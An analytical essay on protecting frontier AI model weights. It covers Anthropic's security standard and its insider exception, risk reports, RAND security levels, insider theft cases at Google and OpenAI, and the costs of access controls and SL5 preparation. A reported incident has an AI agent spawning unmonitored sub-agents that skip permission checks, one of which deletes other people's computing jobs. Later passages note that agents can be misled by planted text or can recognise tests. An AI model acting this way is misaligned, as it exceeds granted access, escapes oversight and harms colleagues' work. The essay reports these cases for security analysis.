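Anthropic estimated in the policy that meeting the standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. A company with 4,000 employees would need 200 to 400 people for this work. If each costs $600,000 a year, the total is $120 million to $240 million a year. That is less than the $347 million in the invented Gordon–Loeb budget, but it leaves out equipment and the cost of slowing other work. The estimate measures effort, not how much safer the weights become, but a board can compare it with its own company's payroll.

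In October 2024, Anthropic described its security plans, which included temporary rather than permanent access to weights, approval from a second person, checks on every outside software package, and fake model weights to attract intruders. By the time it published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

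A developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, because RAND's third tier of attacker includes a single insider and ASL-3 does not require protection against insiders who can access the weights.

### The exception for insiders

Before May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. An insider is sophisticated if they have permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and basic if they have no access. The policy therefore no longer covered an angry researcher who could copy the weights without foreign help.

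The new wording took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. That is hard to accept, because the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights, only against those who would first have to break into the systems that hold them. A company that cannot stop the first group should admit it rather than claim a protection it lacks. But the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard to fit its existing defences, when it could have delayed the model and improved them.

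Anthropic can still take measures against an attacker that the standard leaves out. The controls planned in 2024 included an insider threat programme and tests that imitated a dishonest employee, and a rule that two people must approve access hinders anyone acting alone. Under the exception, Anthropic no longer has to show that these measures are enough.

#### Who counts as an insider

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably did not meet its own standard because of the companies that rent it computing power. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people at those companies could reach the weights through the machines they control, and Google sells a competing model. If a group of these people tried it, they would on an ordinary reading be a corporate espionage team, which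 ASL-3 is supposed to stop. The post argues that the exclusion for groups with the resources of a state would not cover them, because no state would be behind the attack.

Anthropic's security chief replied briefly that the May 2025 change addressed the objection, and another employee said the threat was out of scope. The critic inferred that Anthropic must be treating senior people at the cloud companies as sophisticated insiders. But the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an Amazon executive. The critic estimates that, on this reading, the exception leaves out hundreds of people with both opportunity and motive.

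Anthropic may be right to think the danger is small, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose other customers and some of its executives might go to prison. But that would be a judgement about probability, and a list of attackers was meant to make such judgements unnecessary. The dispute also shows that such a list gives outsiders little assurance if the company can decide later who belongs in each category.

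### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company still considered the risk of the most serious harms low, but higher than before.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop states that combine new zero-days into an attack, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently protects its weights against these attackers.

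Anthropic's reason for leaving states out of its standard seems to have changed. In 2024 it expected states to gain little from stealing the model, but in 2026 it points out that nobody can reliably stop them. A developer can accept the gap and spend nothing on closing it if a thief would gain little. But if the thief would gain a lot and nobody can stop the theft, the developer has a reason to spend heavily on new defences or to reconsider creating the model. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic says it is investing to close the gap, which fits the second case better.

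Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with weaker security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. And the company is checking customers more carefully and making distillation harder, which makes theft more attractive as a way to obtain its models' abilities. A developer that spends $50 million on stopping distillation may therefore have to spend more on guarding the weights as well, because some of the people it shuts out will look for another way to obtain its models' abilities.

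The report lists ten controls for protecting weights, including approval by two people, limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys and a requirement that people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but it redacted them and didn't say which controls they concern. Publishing the caveats could help a thief, but without them readers can't tell whether all ten controls work or only the four that have no caveats.

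#### Safeguards that were not working

Two incidents in the report show how a standard can fail after a company adopts it. In one, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology content from May 2025, when ASL-3 took effect, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic searched the surviving transcripts and found no worrying misuse.

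In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. One of these agents deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from this damage, but someone quietly copying a file would have left no such sign.

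Neither incident involved stolen weights, and the first concerned the deployment standard rather than the security standard. But both lasted or spread because nobody was checking, and a failure in a limit on outgoing data could go unnoticed for the same reason. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the document moderately reassuring because of that disclosure, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them.

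### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Faisal. Rosen, the former White House official, said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies describe the risk and what they spend on security. She said they could do much more and should "frankly be required to", Mehta reports. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the developers.

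Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because many of the defences that separate SL2 from SL3, such as who can open the weights and what happens when someone tries, can't be seen from outside. An outsider could rate a company too low by missing a good control, or too high by trusting one that doesn't work, as anyone who trusted Anthropic's biology filters during those eleven months would have done.

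The objection also matters less for the main finding than it might seem, because Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that it could not stop sophisticated insiders or the strongest state attacks. Full access might change the assessment from slightly below SL3 to slightly above it, but could hardly raise it to SL4. RAND and Anthropic therefore agree that the company falls short of SL4, which is the gap that worries Rosen. They may disagree about whether it has reached SL3, and full access would help most in settling that question.

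Neuberger's criticism is harder to assess because neither company's spending on weight security is public. A company that describes a catastrophic risk but spends little on preventing it is either exaggerating the risk or neglecting its duty. Either developer could instead be spending heavily on work that takes years to finish. Both have been recruiting, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who says spies now target large technology companies the same way they target countries.

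Some weaknesses have been simple enough to exploit without a spy agency's resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. This is limited evidence about SL3, because a company may protect its weights much more strongly than the rest of its network. Still, a team of that size is well within the range of attackers both companies' defences are meant to stop.

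### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies based on the same idea. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability. A model that reaches High needs security controls to match, such as layered defences and tight limits on access. For some abilities at Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate controls. The framework describes good security practice but doesn't link each threshold to one of RAND's tiers of attacker.

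Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

The three companies set different levels of protection for similar abilities. For models that can help with biological weapons, Anthropic calls for ASL-3, which aims to stop organised crime and corporate spies, while Google DeepMind calls for SL2, which RAND designed to stop a single capable professional. Google DeepMind reserves its strongest protection for models that can do AI research, possibly because a rival state would gain most from them. The policies aren't inconsistent, but they show that testing a model's abilities isn't enough to determine how much protection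 it needs.

### The judgement inside a threshold

Choosing a security standard for a dangerous model means deciding how much risk to accept, even if nobody writes the number down. A hypothetical example can show how to work out that number. The example again assumes that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion.

Suppose that defences against criminals cost $1.5 billion a year and lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. They are worth it to society if the average theft costs at least $15 billion. The developer's own loss accounts for $10 billion of that, so the expected harm to outsiders has to be at least $5 billion, which requires at least one theft in 2,000 to lead to the catastrophe. Defences against states cost another $3 billion and lower the chance by a further 5 points, so they are worth buying only if the average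 theft costs at least $60 billion, which requires at least one theft in 200 to lead to the catastrophe.

A developer that buys the first set of defences and refuses the second is acting as though the true figure lies between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, even if neither number appears in its policy. If its biologists think the figure is 1 in 50, its standard is too low, however carefully it tests its models. This inference doesn't apply to a developer that wants the stronger defences but can't yet build them, which is roughly how Anthropic describes itself. That developer has accepted the risk because it prefers having the model to waiting.

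A threshold has an advantage over the calculation. People can agree that a model needs more protection if it can coach a novice through making a virus, even if they disagree about whether one theft in 200 or one in 2,000 would end in disaster. They can also test whether a model has that ability.

#### Deciding whether a model has crossed

The tests have become harder to interpret as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling out this capability was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". By August, according to ai.rud.is, models were scoring so highly on Anthropic's best research tests that the company could no longer learn much from the results.

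Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the rigour of the analysis and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR did not say that the risk was high. An inadequately supported conclusion is still a serious problem when the security budget depends on knowing what a model can do.

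How a threshold is defined can matter as much as how models are tested against it. Version 3.0 described one research threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the progress of AI. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same scarce chips, so a model could double their productivity without reaching the threshold.

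Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for some dangers, including cyberattacks, although ai.rud.is found that hacking ability drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. Anthropic did hold back Mythos 5 from general release because of that ability. But a company that decides case by case is no longer tying protection to set thresholds, and its security team can't predict those decisions when planning next year's budget.

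#### Changing the rule when it binds

A company can change a standard it wrote itself. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer work. It also changed a requirement for a safety margin in its tests because it could not reliably measure that margin. Both changes are defensible, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but each made the rule easier to meet after the company had missed it, as did the change on insiders seven months later.

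Mowshowitz expects AI companies to keep doing this. They will change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model that technically crosses it seems harmless, and will probably treat a model that seems dangerous as though it had crossed one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases, but argues that companies should honour their commitments even when they seem ill-suited to a particular model, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to make exceptions. Mowshowitz also says that a company that can never relax its rules will make them weak from the start.

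*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who said in 2024 that voluntary rules work only for a time, and that competitive pressure takes over as AI approaches human ability. Anthropic's record partly supports this. The company has since added reports, outside reviews and many controls, but it has also given up the condition that would have been most expensive to meet.

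One remedy would be to separate the people who set the standard from those who want to release the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report. Even if it had, the reviewer could have criticised Anthropic's reasoning but could not have required the company to reach SL4.

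### When rivals stay exposed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the rewrite by arguing that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the world may end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and the overall risk does not rise much. Google DeepMind observes that one developer's security measures do far less good if others do not adopt them.

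The argument that one developer can do little by improving its security alone is partly right. Suppose that four developers have equally dangerous models and each faces an independent 20% chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 59%. If one developer lowers its own chance to 2%, the overall chance falls only to 50%. If all four do so, it falls to 8%. The first developer might spend billions and leave the world almost as exposed as before, particularly if thieves who fail there target the other developers instead.

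This is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer, but a weaker one for a developer deciding what to do in the meantime. Reducing the risk of a large enough catastrophe by nine percentage points is worth a great deal, and somebody has to build the first working example of strong security before a regulator can demand it from the rest. Each of the four developers could also make the same argument about the other three. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic commits to delay development if it holds a clear lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also commits to match or exceed its competitors' protections, but matching them does little if they are all at SL3.

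The argument is weakest for a developer whose model is better than anyone else's, because a thief cannot get an equivalent from another developer. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal system, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that it would not release it. Mowshowitz thought it was probably the best model in the world. Nobody could buy access to it or download an equivalent, so a state that wanted Model 2 had to steal it from Anthropic, however badly rivals protected their weights.

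## Insider controls: the Google theft and the OpenAI recording case

An employee who has permission to open a file can copy it without breaking in. Anthropic's security standard does not cover the employees best placed to do this, and RAND's scale first requires defences against them at SL3. Two American criminal cases give some evidence about insiders at AI developers, though neither involved model weights. An engineer at Google copied trade secrets about chips and data centres for about a year, and prosecutors accuse an engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

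### A year of copying at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022. He copied material from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

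The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems that join thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and the software that divides work among them. They would help someone build a machine for training large models, but they contained no trained model. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding told potential investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

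Google already had many of the usual defences. It logged certain data transfers, required a second factor at login and limited the most sensitive papers to staff whose work involved them. An alarm went off if someone's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. But Ding's job gave him access to the papers, and the indictment says using the notes application helped him avoid immediate detection.

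In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload that Ding had made from China to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after he had made the first one. Camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, so that he would appear to be in the office.

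A jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of that proof but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

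The defence argued that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is worrying for security teams because a disorganised thief went unnoticed for more than a year at one of the world's richest technology companies, and a careful one might never have been caught.

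The Google theft is weaker evidence about weights, because documents are much smaller. At 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages are about 42 megabytes of plain text. With transfers capped at one megabyte a second, copying them out would take less than a minute, while a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days. Google's failure to notice the documents leaving doesn't show that it would have missed a theft of its weights.

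### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company asked its own AI models to identify the device.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations against an engineer who joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors say cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and reportedly found his identity card and a similar recorder. Prosecutors also say he used an office tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars,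 and they cite chatbot prompts about building a recorder.

The engineer was arrested and charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept speech. OpenAI and the FBI say there was a device, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). No court has decided who put it there, and the engineer is presumed innocent. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and the public does not know whether it picked up anything useful or whether anyone else was waiting to receive the recordings.

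If the allegations are true, the OpenAI case shows that a company has to protect conversations as well as files, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI guards its weights. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers want tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access. That advice fits the Google case better than the OpenAI case, where the accused engineer had no permission to be in the room. Locks and regular searches for hidden devices would have helped more there than a shorter list of authorised staff.

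### How many people should have access

The simplest insider control is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in any year, and that these chances are independent. With n people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| People with access | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over ten years |
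|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The 1-in-10,000 figure is invented, and court records can't supply a real one because they contain only the thieves who got caught.

The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed about whether a developer should cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The developer would then have fewer people to vet, watch and protect from bribery or threats. But many specialists train, run, repair and study a large model, and shutting most of them out could slow the work a lot.

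The table suggests that most of the benefit of restricting access comes before the number of people with access falls to the low tens. If a theft costs the developer $10 billion, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 saves it about $900 million a year in expected loss. Cutting from 50 to 20 saves only another $30 million a year. If one theft in 100 also led to a $10 trillion catastrophe, that second cut would be worth about $330 million a year to society, so people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe will disagree about whether to make it.

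Even the first cut could cost more than it saves. $900 million is about 1.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, and a short delay to a new model might cost that much. It would help a developer to count how many employees opened the weights file last month and how many of them could have done the same work without it.

#### When the chances are not independent

A foreign intelligence service can choose whom to approach. If it tries to recruit ten people with access to the weights each year, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of agreeing, its chance of recruiting at least one that year is about 2%, whether 1,000 people have access or 50. Keeping the number small still makes it easier to warn and support everyone who has access.

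Grievances can also affect many people at once. Suppose nobody would steal in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps after mass redundancies, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing. Each person's long-run average is still 1 in 10,000 a year. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one theft averages 6.3% a year, which is lower than before, but it reaches 63% in the bad year. Two angry colleagues may also work together in such a year. A developer planning redundancies therefore has a reason to tighten access beforehand.

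The list also has to include people who could give themselves access, such as system administrators. Counting only the researchers who use the model would greatly understate the risk.

### What the other controls cost

Most employees need a model's answers or measurements of its behaviour, not the file itself. A developer can keep the weights on a server and let staff reach them through a program that runs approved tasks and has no export command. A thief then has to find a flaw in the program or recruit one of the few people who maintain it. The burden falls mostly on researchers who study the weights directly, because every new kind of experiment needs a new approved task. This approach works much less well for documents, since anyone who can read a page can retype or photograph it.

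When someone does need the file, the developer can require a second person to approve access. Suppose staff make 200 requests a day, each of which takes five minutes of an approver's time and leaves the requester idle for 15. At $300 an hour, that costs about $5 million over 250 working days, which is small compared with a $10 billion theft. Waiting for approval is a bigger problem when a service fails at three in the morning and the second engineer is asleep.

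The second person also has to check the request properly. If approvers accept half of a thief's requests, the yearly chance of theft with 1,000 people having access is still 4.9%, about half the original figure. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. Colleagues do each other favours, so an approver can help a thief without knowing about the theft.

Monitoring reduces employees' trust in their company. Suppose a system flags nine in ten thieves and, each year, one in 100 honest employees. Among 1,000 people who each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of stealing in a given year, it will flag about ten honest people every year and one thief every 11 years. Investigators would question around 110 innocent colleagues for each guilty one, and would get used to hearing innocent explanations. Google accepted Ding's explanation for three weeks, although a search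 of its logs would have exposed him at once. If the system monitored only 50 people, it would flag an honest person about once every two years, and investigators could take each case more seriously.

The main drawback of vetting is that it slows hiring, and a good candidate may take another job during a check that lasts months. It would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after he joined. The first emails in which he discussed a job with a Chinese start-up are from a month after the copying began. Repeated checks on outside work might have caught him sooner, since he was pitching to investors, but employees would have to accept questions about their private business for as long as they stay.

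Compartments limit what any one person can take. If a developer divides its secrets equally among ten groups of 100 people, the chance that somebody steals something is still 9.5%, but one thief gets only a tenth of the material. Google had restricted access to its documents by job, but Ding's job covered the hardware, the software and the models they supported. The files he stole fell into seven categories of trade secret. Narrower compartments might have left him with less, but they would also have made it harder for engineers to fix software for chips whose design documents they couldn't read.

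### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Compartments matter most for protecting the ideas behind AI models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. The researchers list 44 ways to steal or leak these ideas, in nine categories, and define five levels of protection, called insight security levels (ISLs). A developer needs suitable protection for its weights first, because the weights can reveal some of the ideas used to create them.

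A developer can keep weights on a few servers and monitor the data leaving them. Ideas are harder to contain because they are also in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them, and some are short enough to share in a brief conversation or read at a glance from a screen. Limits on data transfer don't apply to what a researcher remembers, and the developer can't take that knowledge back when the researcher leaves.

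The experts rated recruiting or exploiting people as a feasible way to steal weights only from OC3 upward, the tier of organised criminals and insiders. They rated the same methods, along with other human and procedural failures, as highly feasible ways of obtaining ideas at every tier, including amateurs. Often no disloyalty is needed, because an employee can give an idea away in a conference talk or over dinner.

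"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, for models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival that stole a year's worth of ideas could get results that would otherwise need about three times as many chips. The rival would still have to pay for training, whereas a thief with the weights could run the model at once. But a good idea can improve several later models, while a set of weights loses much of its value within months.

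The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, a programme for detecting insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could probably manage it. ISL4 and ISL5 call for isolated buildings shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and what researchers may discuss. Some of these measures might require government help and years of preparation. They would also disrupt research more than the equivalent protection for weights, because the restrictions apply to people throughout the working day.

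These drawbacks are another reason to choose a lower security level for ideas than for weights. Each level above ISL3 further restricts the conversations that produce new ideas, and rivals may discover the same technique anyway.

### AI agents with staff access

An AI agent that runs experiments or repairs code often needs the same permissions as an engineer. If a developer limits access to the weights to 50 people, and each runs 20 agents with the same access, 1,000 agents can also reach the weights. An agent can misuse its access because of a fault in its training, a careless instruction, or text that an outsider has planted for it to read.

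The calculation used for people works badly for AI agents. Agents built on the same model are close to copies of each other, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead many. Most years might pass without trouble, and then hundreds of agents could fail on the same day. For the same reason, a second agent built on the same model is a poor choice for approving the first one's requests.

Agents can make requests faster than people can approve them. If one agent made 1,000 requests a day and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take ten people working full-time. A developer would have to limit what the agent can ask for, or let most requests through unchecked.

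Other controls are easier to apply to agents than to people. A developer can grant an agent access for a single task, withdraw it when the task ends, and record every command without invading anyone's privacy. It can also test an agent with fake weights thousands of times before trusting it with real ones, though good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour later if the agent can recognise the test. These controls help only if the monitoring covers every agent, and it did not cover the agents that deleted other people's jobs at Anthropic.

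### Openness, whistleblowing and fairness

Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so secrecy slows them down. If strict compartments reduced a developer's yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to 2.5-fold while its rivals kept the faster pace, it would fall behind by about two months a year and lose a four-month lead in two years. Safety work could also suffer, because people looking for a model's faults often need to know how it was trained. This is a strong objection to treating every idea as a secret, but a weaker one to locking up the weights, provided that researchers can still run the experiments they need.

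Insider controls can also hinder whistleblowers. An employee who wants to report a hidden danger may need to copy documents, and a system built to catch thieves will flag that employee too. But whistleblowers rarely need the weights, which prove very little about what managers knew. A developer can therefore guard the weights strictly with little effect on whistleblowing. For documents, it needs a way for staff to take evidence to the board or a regulator without revealing their identity to the security team or their managers.

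Suspicion can fall unfairly on foreign-born staff. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country. It also reports that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Prosecutors proved that Ding stole trade secrets but not that he did it for a government, and his conviction is no basis for judging anyone else by where they were born.

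Screening by birthplace would also be weak security. If a company barred 300 of its 1,000 people with access because of their origins, and the other 700 each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would still be 6.8%. Limiting access to the 50 people who need the weights would lower it to 0.5%. Rules based on access apply to everyone who can reach the weights and don't give a company a reason to turn away good researchers. Some rules that look neutral need more care. Google limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China. Such a rule most affects people with family there, so a company that uses one should make it easy for them to visit without harming their careers.

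## Security Level 5: whether to build protection before it is needed

A developer can shorten the list of people with access to its weights in an afternoon, but vetting a whole workforce, constructing a shielded building or getting a new security feature into a chip takes years. If the developer starts that work only once a model has become dangerous, the model will have weaker protection until the work is finished. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to start early so that they can move to SL5 soon after deciding they need it. SL5 is RAND's security level for resisting the top-priority operations of the strongest states.

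### What the SL5 standard requires

The task force began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), has 43 controls in ten families and supplements the US government's main catalogue of security controls. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not commit either company to the standard.

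The draft covers only work with a long lead time. A developer that met all 43 of its controls would still need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards. The goal is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer have it in place within six months of deciding to.

| Area | Main requirements | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different makers | Can any long-distance link resist a state? |
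| Buildings | Windowless rooms with radio shielding and interlocking doors, and always two authorised people inside | Does it mean much if a company certifies its own rooms? |
| Chips | Memory closed to the host computer, encrypted links between chips, resistance to tampering | Will suitable chips exist in time? |
| Workforce | Five levels of vetting; only people at the top level may enter secure rooms without an escort | Is private vetting good enough without government help? |
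| Incoming data | Quarantine and screening for material that could corrupt a model | Can any method reliably detect it? |

The weights stay in smaller areas of the isolated network called weight enclaves. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed, and nobody can write programs interactively there. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

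That cap limits how much work the model can do. Suppose the weights fill five terabytes and the developer wants stealing them to take five years. Data can then leave at about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 8,000 tokens a second. If each AI agent doing research produces 50 tokens a second, the enclave can serve only about 160 agents at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's written reasoning before its answers leave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, this would raise the limit to about 1,600 agents.

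Training is harder to fit under the cap because a run spread over several buildings has to exchange far more data than the cap allows. Staff would have to carry the data between sites on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such training may be infeasible. One speculative alternative is to exchange updates by disk once a day.

Chips have one of the earliest deadlines, because their makers have to design in the security features before manufacture, and a developer that waits for the finished product is too late to ask for changes. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, whereas the standard requires the AI chip to control that isolation itself. Commercial chip makers also don't design against physical attacks.

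Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. That developer would earn more by using its best model for research inside the company than by serving customers with it, so cutting the model off from the internet would cost less than it does today. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that, on the default path, developers will probably reach automated research before they reach SL5.

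### Preparation as an option

In finance, an option is a right, bought now, to do something later, such as buy a share at a fixed price. The holder uses it only if doing so turns out to be worthwhile. Similarly, a developer that prepares for SL5 pays for designs, buildings and vetting now, but accepts the inconvenience of running SL5 only if a model requires it.

Every figure in this example is invented. Preparation costs $3 billion. A developer that has prepared can switch SL5 on in six months, while one that has not needs three years, so preparation shortens the exposure by 2.5 years. The chance that the developer will ever need SL5 is 30%. On average, preparation saves 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 years of exposure, so it pays if

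cost of a year's exposure > $3 billion / 0.75 = $4 billion

The cost of a year's exposure is the expected loss that SL5 would have prevented that year. The company in the hypothetical Gordon–Loeb budget faced a 20% yearly chance of theft and would lose $10 billion from one. If one theft in 1,000 also led to a $10 trillion catastrophe, and SL5 would have prevented every theft, a year's exposure would cost $4 billion. The company would bear only $2 billion of that, so it would not prepare if it counted only its own losses. If one theft in 100 led to the catastrophe, a year's exposure would cost $22 billion, and preparation would be worth more than five times its price.

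Small changes in the other assumptions also move the break-even point:

| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a year's exposure |
|---|---|
| None | $4 billion |
| 10% chance of needing SL5 | $12 billion |
| 60% chance of needing SL5 | $2 billion |
| Switching on takes 18 months | $6.7 billion |
| SL5 prevents only half of the expected loss | $8 billion |
| Keeping the preparations up to date costs another $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
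| $1 billion of the preparation would be worth having anyway | $2.7 billion |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The six months is a target, and meeting it depends on chips and vetting methods that do not yet exist. A developer could test it with a drill, timing how long it takes to move one model behind whatever SL5 defences it has finished. Upkeep matters because AI developers replace their chips every few years, and a secure building full of obsolete chips would protect a new model poorly.

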